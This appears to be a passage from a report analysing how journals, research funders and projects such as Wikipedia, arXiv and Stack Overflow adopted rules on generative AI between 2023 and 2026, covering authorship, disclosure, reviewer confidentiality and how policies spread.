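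The Council of Science Editors (CSE), an association of journal editors, approved its guidance on 6 April. In *CSE Guidance on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Jackson, Landis and colleagues (2023) recommended that journals ask authors about AI when they submit a paper and when they revise it. ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in May. EMWA, an association of medical writers, announced the change to its members on 20 May in *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023). On 31 May, Zielinski and colleagues replaced WAME's first statement with a longer one, which cites ICMJE's update and adds a rule for reviewers.

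The table compares seven of these texts.

| Date in 2023 | Text | What it relies on | Reason for barring AI authors | Evidence it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | ICML | Caution | Does not address authorship | None, and it says there has been no time to gather any |
| 20 January | Zielinski and colleagues, for WAME | ICMJE's authorship criteria | No responsibility, understanding or legal standing | Studies of false references and of readers misled by abstracts |
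| 26 January | *Nature* | Openness in science | No accountability | Reports that scientists struggle to spot AI abstracts |
| 26 January | *Science* | Its licence, which authors sign | No accountability or originality | A study in which reviewers caught 63% of fake abstracts |
| 13 February | COPE | WAME and the JAMA Network | No responsibility or legal standing | None |
| 6 April | Jackson and colleagues, for CSE | CSE's and ICMJE's authorship criteria | No responsibility, cannot hold copyright | None |
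| May | ICMJE | Its own criteria | No responsibility | None |

The large publishers wrote their rules over the same period. In *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, Purdy compared policies from publishers, journals and other bodies, including Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, JAMA and WAME. All of them barred AI authors because AI did not meet their definitions of an author. STM's guidelines for publishers followed later in 2023, and ICMJE (2024) revised its AI advice again the next January.

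### Why the authorship rule needed no experiment

Under the authorship rule, a chatbot cannot be an author because an author must be able to answer for the paper, and a chatbot cannot answer for anything. ICMJE's criteria already required authors to be accountable. A chatbot cannot meet that requirement because of its moral and legal standing, which would be the same if it wrote better papers. Editors therefore don't need to study papers with chatbot bylines to know that a program cannot sign a conflict-of-interest statement.

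This also makes copying much less worrying than in an information cascade, where followers go wrong because they can see a decision but not the evidence behind it. COPE's argument is two sentences long, and any editor who read its statement could check the reasoning. An editor who did so and then adopted the rule had as good a reason for it as COPE had, even if the wording was COPE's.

The first of two serious objections is that the argument settles the question by definition. Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, who edit bioethics and humanities journals, raised this objection to their own rule in *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (2023). They accepted that AI might one day write as well as human authors do, but defended the rule because their journals exist to build a community of people who think responsibly about ethical questions, not just to publish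 good papers. This defence is reasonable for a bioethics journal but weaker for one whose readers mainly want correct results. Such a journal would have to rely on the need for someone to answer questions about errors.

The philosopher Neil Levy made the second objection in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024). He agreed that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but pointed out that many human co-authors can't either. In a large medical study, one person may understand only the statistics and another only the patients at one hospital, and sometimes nobody understands the whole study. If journals applied ICMJE's criteria strictly, they would have to remove many people from bylines, including bylines in ICMJE's member journals.

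Levy saw three options. Journals could drop accountability, and then they might have to admit that some AIs already deserve authorship. They could enforce the criteria, which would exclude AIs along with many humans. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which he thought would change current practice least. That would still exclude chatbots, which can't answer even for a paragraph they wrote, so only the first option would allow AI authors.

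But Levy's argument weakens the claim that the rule merely applied an existing condition. The condition existed in writing, but journals often did not hold human authors to it. Under ICMJE's own text, deciding who qualifies is the authors' job and "not the role of journal editors", yet editors made that decision for chatbots.

### Whether the same argument covers disclosure

A disclosure rule is meant to give readers and editors useful information they would not otherwise have. Whether it does depends on what authors do, which nobody can deduce from the definition of an author.

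Zielinski and colleagues found a precedent in ICMJE's advice that papers should acknowledge writing assistance, but the comparison is imperfect. Acknowledging a human editor gives credit and may imply that the editor endorses the paper, so ICMJE advises journals to require the corresponding author to get the editor's written permission. Acknowledging ChatGPT does neither and serves mainly to warn readers. Disclosing AI that took part in the research itself has a much better precedent. Kaebnick and colleagues compare it to naming the statistics software behind an analysis, which readers need to know to judge or repeat the work. This old principle supports disclosing AI in the methods section, but gives much less support for disclosing AI that improved the prose.

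Kaebnick and colleagues gave four reasons for the rule as a whole. Disclosure would alert readers to possible errors, help them see where bias came from, expose imitation of living scholars, and inform public debate about AI. All four depend on authors disclosing honestly. The first also requires that the papers with disclosures be the ones that need extra checking. They may not be, because an author careful enough to fill in the statement is probably more likely than average to have checked the references.

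A disclosure rule that many authors ignore could mislead readers. One commenter at COPE's forum said publishers should expect all content to come from human authors unless they declare otherwise. Under that assumption, if few authors declare their use of AI, most AI-assisted papers will pass as entirely human work. In its report on JAMA's latest guidance, RheumNow, a news site for rheumatologists, says that disclosure rates have been very low and that some authors did not disclose for fear that editors would judge their papers unfairly.

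None of the 2023 texts in the table estimated how many authors would comply or proposed a way to find out. Jackson and colleagues admitted that journals would have to rely on authors until detection tools improved. *Nature* answered "perhaps" to the question of whether editors could detect AI text. The committees could hardly have had good data within a few months of ChatGPT's release, but they could have presented the disclosure rule as a trial and set a date to review the results. None did, though WAME made a weaker commitment, saying that it expected to revise its advice as the technology changed.

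The policies also suggest that principle determined the authorship rule but not the disclosure rule. Purdy found that Elsevier asked for a statement with a set title just before the references, Oxford University Press asked for disclosure in both the cover letter and the paper, and Taylor & Francis asked authors only to acknowledge AI use "appropriately".

### The bans on AI-written text

ICML and *Science* both banned AI-written text in January 2023, but for quite different reasons. ICML's program chairs said they did not know enough. They wrote in *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* that ChatGPT was less than two months old, that nobody had settled who owns its output or whether that output is new, and that their decisions affected people's careers. They therefore chose to be cautious for one year and study the effects.

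The chairs published this clarification after complaints. VentureBeat's *That's so meta* quotes a doctoral student who used language models as a non-native speaker of English and did not understand the "blanket ban". The clarification allowed authors to edit and polish their own text with AI. The chairs also said that they would not screen submissions for AI text, because it was hard to detect, and would investigate only when someone raised a significant concern. The ban on generated text therefore relied almost entirely on authors' honesty, much as a disclosure rule does.

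Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, thought their existing rules already excluded AI text. In *Science* (2023), he wrote that authors had for years signed a licence certifying that their work was "an original", and that text from ChatGPT did not qualify because it was "plagiarized from ChatGPT". The new policy banned AI-generated text, figures, images and graphics and made violations scientific misconduct, but exempted data sets that researchers had deliberately generated with AI. Thorp also supported the ban because reviewers in one study had caught only 63 per cent of the abstracts that ChatGPT wrote, so a lot of such text could reach the literature. Most of the misconduct his journals dealt with came from people paying too little attention, and he thought shortcuts made this worse.

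The plagiarism argument does not justify a ban. Plagiarism means passing off work as one's own, so an author who says which paragraphs came from ChatGPT has not committed it. Thorp seems to have held this view shortly before the editorial. He told Stokel-Walker that AI text "without proper citation" could count as plagiarism, which implies that text with a citation might be acceptable. The editorial, published eight days after that story, rules out cited text too and does not explain the change. "Original" may mean more than "not plagiarised", and a journal can insist that its authors write their own papers. But that is a decision about what to publish, and other editors can reasonably decide differently.

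The 63 per cent detection rate is also a problem for the ban, because reviewers who miss more than a third of AI abstracts when they are looking for them will not be able to enforce it. Kaebnick and colleagues called the policy too broad and possibly impossible to enforce. The best argument for the ban is Thorp's point about attention, since an author who has to write every sentence has to think about every sentence. He offered no evidence that AI use had made authors more careless, and there was probably none in January 2023. *Science* later dropped the ban.

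The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members study language technology, faced the same question in the same season as ICML, a prominent conference in a neighbouring field that had acted first. ACL (2023) mentions ICML's policy and borrows its point that nobody knows who should get credit for generated text, but ACL's conference chairs chose a different rule, based on disclosure. They added a question about writing assistants to a checklist that authors already had to complete, showed the answers to reviewers, and published them with accepted papers. Authors did not have to disclose help with language alone. The chairs discouraged authors from taking both ideas and text from a model, but let them argue their case to the reviewers.

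### Which explanation fits which step

A common cause best explains the authorship rule in January. By 18 January, two days before WAME published anything, Skipper had given *Nature*'s reason to Stokel-Walker in nearly the words of the later editorial. Zielinski and colleagues record that they looked up ICMJE's criteria that same day. So neither *Nature* nor WAME could have taken the argument from the other's published rule. MDedge's *Is ChatGPT a friend or foe of medical publishing?* quotes Daniel Solomon, the editor of a rheumatology journal, giving the same reason in his own words. The disagreement over AI text also suggests a common cause. *Nature* and *Science* ruled in the same week and agreed on what the principle of accountability settles, but they disagreed on AI text, which it leaves open.

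From February onwards, the influence of professional bodies is much easier to see. COPE cites WAME, CSE cites ICMJE, and WAME's second statement cites ICMJE's update. The wording also shows links that the citations leave out. WAME's January text requires humans to ensure "appropriate attribution of all quoted material, including full citations", and ICMJE's section on AI uses the same words without mentioning WAME. So WAME took a principle from ICMJE, ICMJE took sentences from WAME, and WAME then cited ICMJE. Their policies are therefore not two independent endorsements.

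CSE's guidance suggests that journals ask authors for the "query structure, syntax" of their use of AI. WAME had used the same phrase in January. The phrase is language for searching a database and an odd way to describe a conversation in plain English, so the match is hard to explain without copying. CSE cites its own authorship criteria and ICMJE's, but not WAME.

Kaebnick and colleagues come closest to describing their own part in a cascade. They wrote that publishing seemed to have reached a consensus against AI authors, which "creates a strong presumption in favor of acceptance". These editors openly counted other people's decisions as a reason, but they also examined the argument for themselves and rejected *Science*'s ban, so they did not simply follow. Nothing in the record looks like learning from results. ICML promised to study the effects of AI text, but it made the promise when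 it announced its ban, and no text in the table reports a trial or an audit of a rule.

These documents cannot fully show how the rules spread. CSE's guidance and ICMJE's update both say that chatbots cannot be responsible for the work "and these responsibilities are required for authorship". CSE approved its sentence on 6 April and ICMJE published in May, which suggests that ICMJE copied CSE, but CSE's committee may have seen an ICMJE draft, or both may have used a third text. ICMJE's members meet only once a year, so its publication dates are weak evidence of when they settled on their wording. Sigurdsson told Stokel-Walker in January that arXiv's board had already held internal discussions, but there is no public record of them.

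The same people also appear on several committees. Besides JAMA and WAME, ICMJE's members include *Nature Medicine*, which belongs to Springer Nature. Lapeña, who edits a Philippine journal, co-wrote both of WAME's statements. His journal then republished the second one and rewrote its instructions to authors to match ICMJE's update. A list of these documents would show the journal following two international authorities, but not that its editor had helped write the advice of one of them.

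## Documents: how funders made their rules

Research funders also wrote their first AI policies in 2023, but in response to a different problem. Journals had received papers that listed chatbots as authors, while funders had learned that some of their peer reviewers were pasting confidential grant proposals into ChatGPT. Funders are also outside the COPE and ICMJE network, so their documents help show whether institutions without that shared authority reached similar rules.

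### Why funders began with reviewers

In early April 2023 the neuroscientist Greg Siegle heard a fellow scientist at a conference praise ChatGPT for drafting reviews of proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other listeners nodded. Siegle and some colleagues wrote to warn NIH of "a dangerous precedent". According to a news story in *Science* that July, the letter probably helped bring about the ban that followed.

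On 23 June 2023, NIH announced in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* that reviewers may not use generative AI to analyse a proposal or write a critique of it. NIH presented this as a clarification of its December 2021 notice on confidentiality, issued eleven months before ChatGPT came out, and cited no journal, publisher or umbrella body. It reasoned that a chatbot needs the details of a proposal to criticise it, and that nobody can guarantee where those details go. NIH also rewrote the confidentiality agreement that its reviewers sign.

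The Australian Research Council (ARC) banned its assessors from using generative AI two weeks later, on 7 July. In late June, an anonymous Twitter account had reported that applicants were receiving reviews apparently written by ChatGPT. One review included the words "regenerate response", which ChatGPT displayed beneath its answers. According to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could "compromise integrity"*, a researcher's university complained about one such review, and the ARC's assessment process went ahead without that review. ARC staff may have read NIH's notice, but the suspected ChatGPT reviews gave them sufficient reason to act without it.

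Journals' first rule, on authorship, hardly applies to a grant proposal. In *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, a blog post that accompanied the ban, NIH wrote, "We do not know, or ask, who wrote an application." The writer might be the lead researcher, a junior colleague or a professional grant writer. NIH assumed only that the idea came from the institution and its research team, who are responsible for the proposal whoever wrote it. A journal byline also gives credit, so it matters much more whose name is on it.

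Confidentiality matters more to funders than to journals because a proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, and a rival who learns of it can do the work first. Journals also handle confidential material, but they publish most of what they accept, whereas a rejected proposal may stay private permanently.

Like the rule against chatbot authors, the rule against uploading proposals follows from an older obligation and needs no experiment to support it. But NIH banned more than uploading. Several scientists pointed out on its blog that some models run offline and would keep a proposal secret. *NIH ban on AI in grant review 'lacks technological understanding'* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reported that others complained the same reasoning could forbid googling a research topic. NIH's blog post gave a second reason, which would cover offline models. It said that NIH chooses reviewers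 for their individual expertise, and that AI trained on published opinion would make reviews less original. NIH could have tested this claim about the quality of reviews, but it offered no evidence for it.

### Shared statements and separate ones

On 19 September 2023, a group of British funders, including Cancer Research UK, the Wellcome Trust, the Royal Society and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, released a joint statement. As Smith (2023) reported in *Research funders agree joint approach to generative AI in funding applications*, the statement barred reviewers from using generative AI to assess proposals and required applicants to acknowledge any use of it. The funders wanted consistent standards, so their agreement counts as one decision. UKRI wrote in *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment* that its own policy built on the statement,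 and the director of the Research Excellence Framework, which assesses British universities' research, expected to draw on UKRI's policy.

The German Research Foundation (DFG) published its rules in the same month. The *Statement by the Executive Committee of the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft* (2023) looks more like a journal policy than the other funders' texts do, because it covers authors of publications as well as applicants. Under its rules, only people can be authors, researchers should disclose which models they used and why, and reviewers may not use generative models, to protect confidentiality. The scope is probably wider because the DFG also has its own code of conduct for research. The DFG justified the rules with general principles of research integrity and cited no journal or umbrella body. It admitted that it had only "a rudimentary grasp" of how AI would affect its funding.

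The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, openly copied these rules. In *Influence of generative models of text and image creation in research*, it endorses the DFG's statement and repeats it almost word for word, with its own name in place of the DFG's. A count of policies would show two German funders that treat AI use in a proposal as "neither positive nor negative", although only the DFG worked out that position.

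The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took longer. It had set up an internal working group by July 2023 and published its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) on 14 December. Its rule is narrower than NIH's. Reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools that NSF hasn't approved, but they may put public information into a chatbot. NSF based the rule on reviewers' status as special government employees and on the confidentiality pledge they sign, Form 1230P. It encouraged but did not require applicants to say how they had used AI, because it first wanted to understand what they were doing.

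Canada's federal funders also cited their own agreement on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, which reviewers accept, in the Government of Canada's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence*. Research Professional News reported that the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) set out its position on 28 February 2024 and made researchers wholly responsible for what they produce with AI.

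A common cause explains most of these rules better than copying does. NIH, NSF and the Canadian funders rely on three different confidentiality documents, and their rules vary in scope, as they would if each agency had asked its own lawyers. The agencies may still have talked privately, and funders were watching one another soon afterwards. At a conference in Athens in June 2024, the DFG's Sonja Ochsenfeld-Repp compared the rules of NIH, NSF, the ARC, the SNSF and the British group. In *The impact of generative models for text and image creation* (2024), she reported that all of them prohibited reviewers from using generative models, and that the DFG's rules were consistent with this. This simplified NSF's position, which left reviewers some room. The DFG had adopted its rule nine months earlier, so comparisons like hers can't explain that decision, but they may have made funders more comfortable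 keeping their rules.

### The European Commission's living guidelines

The European Commission set out to coordinate AI guidance and published the first version of its guidelines in March 2024. It called them "living" because it planned to keep revising them. They came out of the European Research Area Forum, where national governments, the Commission and research organisations discuss policy. In the fourth version, the *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), the Commission explains that it started the work in response to "the rapid proliferation of AI guidance" from different institutions and wanted to add "a voice of authority". The references list the guidelines it analysed.

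Any likeness between the Commission's guidelines and earlier policies is deliberate, so it adds little independent support to either. A university that later adopts the Commission's advice is adopting a summary of other institutions' decisions. The summary may still be better than any one of its sources, since its drafters could compare them and leave out the outliers.

The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, and any law or funder's requirement that applies takes precedence over them. The Commission says its recommendations translate current expectations to a setting with more AI, and it invites institutions to adapt them.

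It has revised the text three times in 31 months. Under the March 2024 version, researchers were to keep unpublished work out of online AI tools unless they had some guarantee against its reuse. Ochsenfeld-Repp thought this left the conditions too vague and passed responsibility for protecting the data to whoever used the tool. The October 2026 version puts four principles near the front, including "Confidentiality is non-negotiable". This is much firmer in tone, but reviewers can't tell from the principle alone which tools are confidential enough. The new version also takes account of AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy, and of mathematical problems that AI has recently solved or helped to solve.

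### The reviewer rules come apart

European funders' rules still differed after the guidelines. On 24 March 2026 the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, adopted guidelines that forbid reviewers from using AI to summarise a proposal, assess its merit or draft an evaluation (ERC 2026). Three weeks later the DFG began allowing AI in a supporting role, under a December 2025 decision described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Review Process* (2026).

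To protect confidentiality, the DFG now requires users of its online portal to grant the rights needed to process proposal content, including in AI systems that meet its conditions. Reviewers must use a secure system, check whatever the AI produces, and state whether they used AI when submitting the review.

| Funder | First position on reviewers | Latest position on reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | June 2023: no AI for analysing proposals or writing critiques | July 2025: the same ban, restated |
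| ARC | July 2023: no generative AI | April 2026: help with the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of a drafted assessment |
| British funders | September 2023: no generative AI in peer review | June 2026: no entering of confidential proposals into AI tools to develop a review |
| DFG | September 2023: no generative AI in preparing reviews | April 2026: supporting use in secure systems, with disclosure |
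| SNSF | By June 2024: prohibited | Help with language or literature searches, once reviewers have formed their own opinion, in tools that do not keep the text |
| ERC | July 2023: still to discuss it | March 2026: no AI summaries, assessments or drafts, and no uploads to external systems |

In 2023 concerns about confidentiality led funders to much the same rules, because reviewers were using online chatbots that might keep what users typed. NSF noted at the time that no current system met its standards. Some providers now promise not to store or reuse the text, so a reviewer can keep a proposal secret and still let AI do much of the reviewing. Funders then have to decide how much of a reviewer's judgement AI may replace. Their old confidentiality agreements don't cover that question, and their rules now differ. One would expect this pattern if a common cause, the need for confidentiality,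 had made the early rules similar.

Australia is an exception, since its two main funders moved together. The ARC and the National Health and Medical Research Council released matching policies in April 2026, with a joint statement. Before revising its policy, the ARC surveyed researchers, asking five questions about their experience of AI in assessment and their views of its risks and benefits. The ARC says it loosened the ban because generative AI is now part of many of the tools that assessors already use (ARC, 2026). Assessors still may not use it to help form an opinion of a proposal, and the ARC will remove an assessment if it suspects inappropriate use.

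### NIH's limits on applicants

NIH told applicants in 2023 that it did not ask who wrote a proposal and that they used AI at their own risk. It changed its position in July 2025 with notice NOT-OD-25-132, also published in the Federal Register (NIH, 2025). Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH would not treat a proposal as the applicant's original idea if AI had "substantially developed" it or any section of it. It would also accept no more than six applications a year from a lead researcher, with exceptions for training and conference grants.

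As evidence, NIH reported in the notice that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It did not say how many researchers did this or how it knew that they had used AI. In a separate announcement, *Apply Responsibly* (2025), NIH reported that only 1.3 per cent of applicants had submitted more than six applications in 2024.

This evidence reasonably supports the cap. Reviewers' time is limited, one person cannot plan 40 good projects in a few months, and a cap of six does not affect most applicants. NIH can also enforce it without AI detection, by counting applications. But the cap applies whether or not an applicant used AI, so a researcher who wrote seven proposals by hand can submit only six.

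The originality rule has much less evidence behind it. A count of applications can't show whether the ideas in them are unoriginal. NIH said it would use the latest technology to detect AI-generated content, but detectors analyze wording, so they may not distinguish someone who had an original idea and let AI write it up from someone who asked AI for the idea. The notice also does not define "substantially". If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant.

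Universities adopted NIH's wording even though it leaves "substantially developed" undefined. The University of California, San Francisco requires its lead researchers to certify that a proposal is "not substantially developed by AI", according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. This is coercive isomorphism in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, because the university depends on NIH's money and has copied its wording.

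Other funders have not followed NIH very far. The British group came closest when it revised its joint statement in June 2026. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* bars applicants from generating a whole application, or sections of one, "without human involvement", but it allows them to use AI to help generate ideas and develop hypotheses. A researcher who got a hypothesis from a chatbot and then worked on the draft with it would satisfy the British rule but might well break the American one. The DFG generally permits AI in proposals, and its *AI in Proposal Preparation* states that using AI does not affect the assessment. The ARC holds applicants responsible for the content and treats them as its authors. None of these AI policies caps the number of applications.

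### What studies of proposals have found

Researchers can rarely study proposals because funders keep the unsuccessful ones confidential. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, instead obtained proposals from two large US research universities. Their data included every proposal those universities submitted to NSF (about 1,600) and NIH (about 4,100) with a requested start date between 2021 and 2025, plus the public abstracts of some 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards.

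One study estimated AI use by comparing the words in abstracts from 2021 with those in versions of the same abstracts rewritten by an OpenAI model. It then calculated the share of sentences in later abstracts that looked AI-modified. This share was stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Individual proposals fell into two groups, one with shares near zero and one centred on roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

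Next, they measured each abstract's distinctiveness, or how far it was from what the same agency had funded the year before. Among proposals from the same researcher, those with more AI involvement were closer to recently funded work. Among awards, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at NSF and about four at NIH. Style alone doesn't seem to explain this, since having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed their scores.

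At NIH, the same step from low to high AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher and about 5 per cent more publications from funded projects. Most of the extra papers were not highly cited. At NSF, Qian and colleagues found no significant association with either funding or publications.

These results give some support to NIH's worry about originality. They are also awkward for NIH, because its own review process was somewhat more likely to fund proposals with more AI in them. But the findings are correlations, and researchers may use AI more often for safe, incremental projects, which would be less distinctive anyway. The two universities may not represent the country. The method measures only the wording of abstracts, so it would miss AI use by a researcher who took an idea from a chatbot and wrote it up alone. In a typical AI-assisted abstract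 in the second group, AI had modified about one sentence in eight, which hardly seems like substantial development, although the rest of the proposal could be different.

A Japanese study covers more researchers, but only those who won funding. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026) examined about 12,000 abstracts a year from a category of small grants open to nearly all fields in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*. They trained a classifier on 49,683 abstracts written before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. In testing, it labelled 99.7 per cent of texts correctly.

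| Fiscal year | Abstracts | Classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,747 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 11,745 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 12,258 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 12,447 | 5.6% |
| 2026 | 12,101 | 19.2% |

The classifier wrongly flagged about 0.6 per cent of the human abstracts in testing, so the figures for 2022 and 2023 are roughly what error alone would produce. The later rise is too large to be error of this kind, but its exact size is less certain. When Koshiba and Ida-Kimura tried a word-frequency method like the American one, it put 37.3 per cent of the 2026 abstracts above its threshold, but also 13.7 per cent of those from 2022, when hardly anyone can have been using AI. Both methods show little change until 2024 and a steep increase by 2026. Rates by field ranged from 4.5 per cent in geography and cultural anthropology to 31.9 per cent in applied informatics.

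Japan's rules on AI in these applications date from July 2023, before any measurable increase in its use. They don't prohibit AI and leave researchers to weigh the risks themselves. NIH published its notice six months before the American study appeared. The British and Australian funders revised their rules after the study appeared, but neither the joint statement nor the ARC's policy cites it or any other measurement of AI use in proposals.

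Wellcome may be able to do better. Its policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, requires applicants to declare any substantive use of AI. Wellcome collects the answers for monitoring and doesn't use them to assess applications, so honest applicants have less to fear. It could compare the declarations with text-based estimates like those of Qian and colleagues to get a rough idea of how many applicants use AI without declaring it.

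## Documents: Wikipedia, arXiv, Stack Overflow and open-source software

Most public knowledge projects had trouble with the volume of AI-generated contributions. A chatbot could write an answer, an article or a piece of code in seconds, but volunteers still had to check it by hand. Journals wrote their first AI rules after chatbots were listed as authors, and funders after reviewers pasted confidential proposals into ChatGPT. Neither problem matters much to most public knowledge projects, because Wikipedia articles have no bylines and anyone can read a proposed change to an open-source program.

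### Stack Overflow and arXiv

On 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with the chatbot. They explained that too many of the answers were wrong, yet looked right and took almost no effort to write. Thousands of them had already swamped the volunteers who check the site. The ban cannot have come from journals, whose first rules appeared in January 2023. The moderators were also reacting to a flood of answers on their own site, while the journals were reacting to a few papers that listed ChatGPT as an author. The moderators published no error rate, so outsiders could not check how often the answers were wrong.

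The ban was meant to be temporary but stayed in place, and enforcing it caused a dispute. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told moderators to stop suspending users just because their posts looked like AI text, since it feared that moderators were punishing innocent people. Many moderators went on strike in June and returned in August, after the two sides agreed on what counts as evidence.

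arXiv's first rule looks much more like a journal's. In a statement of 31 January 2023, it told authors not to list AI tools as authors and held each of them responsible for the whole paper, however they had produced it. It already expected authors to report any significant software or instrument, and now it counted text generators among these. *Nature* and *Science* had both published their rules by then, so arXiv could have borrowed from them. But Steinn Sigurdsson, its scientific director, had given *Nature*'s reporter his own reason for refusing chatbot authors about two weeks before, and arXiv's authors mostly write for journals too. A common cause is enough to explain the match.

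arXiv's later rules came from its workload. Its moderators check briefly that a paper is scholarly and on topic, but they do not review it. By 2025 its computer science section was receiving hundreds of survey articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references, and AI had made these very easy to write. From October 2025 the section accepted surveys and position papers only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. In 2026 arXiv added a sanction: a one-year ban for authors whose paper shows beyond doubt that nobody checked the AI's output, for example because it cites papers that do not exist. Afterwards their papers, too, must first pass peer review somewhere else. So arXiv did borrow something from journals in the end, but it was their reviewers' labour, not their rules.

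### English Wikipedia

Wikipedia took much longer to decide. Editors of the English edition began drafting a policy on language models in 2023, and the drafts failed. Many editors thought a ban would be too harsh, because the tools helped them work faster.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and nearly all edits appear immediately, so volunteers check them after publication. Wikipedia's non-binding essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. With AI, a long contribution no longer implies much effort. One volunteer who reviews new articles complained in 2025 that he was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

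In August 2025, Wikipedia adopted its first general remedy for AI-written articles, a faster way to delete them. Removing a bad article usually takes a week of discussion. Under the new criterion, G15, administrators may delete a page at once if a language model plainly wrote it and nobody has reviewed it. The typical evidence is a sentence addressed to the person who asked for the text, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer group that cleans up AI text, called the criterion a "band-aid".

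In November 2025 editors went further and adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the guideline did not cover additions to existing articles and that many editors saw it as a placeholder. Lebleu proposed the replacement, which editors accepted on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age reported the vote as 40 to 2.

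Wikipedia's new guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to "generate or rewrite article content". Editors may still ask for suggestions on their own writing, as long as the model adds no content, and may translate articles from other editions under a separate guideline. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, translators must know the foreign language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct. The version Adair quoted on 23 March let editors use AI to suggest "refinements", but the stricter version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), from 27 March, allows only "basic copyedits".

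The reason given in the guideline is that AI text often breaks Wikipedia's core content policies, which require neutral articles that readers can verify in reliable sources and that contain no original research. These policies are much older than ChatGPT and did not come from journals, but the workload had grown since 2023. 404 Media reports that more and more complaints to administrators concerned language models and that editors were "being overwhelmed". Lebleu also pointed to AI agents, which can edit around the clock. In early March, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and changed others.

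The best measurements come from Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit Wikipedia and accounts for about 19 per cent of the English edition's new active editors. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the organisation ran the 3,078 new articles its participants had written since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram. The detector flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand. Only 7 per cent contained invented sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, which means that a sentence cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. An editor can spot an invented source quickly, but has to find and read a real one to catch a false citation to it, so the staff spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the participants had probably spent writing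 them.

The staff did not report checking a matching set of unflagged articles, so we cannot use the figure to judge how much worse AI text is than student writing in general. It is also not evidence that a ban works. In autumn 2025 Wiki Education trained its participants not to paste in chatbot text, monitored their edits with Pangram and emailed those it flagged. Five per cent added AI text to live articles, compared with the roughly 25 per cent that staff had expected from earlier trends. This is encouraging, but the 25 per cent is a projection, not a result from a comparison group, and few editors outside the programme get that kind of attention.

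Still, English Wikipedia's route to its ban looks more like learning than anything in the journals' early documents. The community rejected a ban in 2023, tried two narrower rules, found them insufficient and then adopted a ban almost unanimously. The vote is limited evidence, though, because only about forty of the many thousands of active editors took part, and those most tired of cleaning up after AI use were probably the most likely to vote.

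### Other language editions

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. The German edition banned AI text five weeks before the English one, in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* gives the result as 208 to 108. That is 65.8 per cent, so the ban would have narrowly failed under the two-thirds majority that several opponents wanted.

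Editors of German Wikipedia may not post text that a language model has written or edited, in articles or on discussion pages. They may use AI to correct spelling and grammar, to translate articles that they then check in full, and to find material that they evaluate themselves. Critics objected that nobody could enforce the ban without reliable ways to detect AI text. The policy partly allows for this, since administrators may block a user only if the evidence is very clear. English Wikipedia's guideline similarly requires more than stylistic signs before anyone is punished. Alex Lum, a long-standing administrator, told Information Age that style is a poor guide because volunteers often point to em dashes as a sign of AI, even though Wikipedia's own house style uses them.

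The German and English bans came close together and have similar exceptions, so the English editors could have followed the German ones, but nothing in the two texts is unusual enough to suggest copying. The English editors had already adopted their narrower guideline in November, and Lebleu's reasons, as Adair reports them, all concern the English site. The two groups could also easily have arrived at the exceptions separately, because correcting grammar and translating an existing article both leave the facts and sources to people.

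Korean Wikipedia editors, by contrast, began by permitting AI text. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, studied WikiVault, a tool that a Korean editor built to translate English articles and draft new ones. The Korean edition has few volunteers and many gaps, so translation was more useful to it than to the English edition. In the tool's first ten months only 55 editors used it, most of them experienced, but they produced 11.1 per cent of new articles and 27.0 per cent of added content with it. WikiVault labels every edit made with it, so other editors could see where it had been used. When it began producing text faster than they could review it, they organised new reviewing efforts and eventually limited its use. The work of checking AI text therefore led Korean editors to restrict it too.

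### Open-source software

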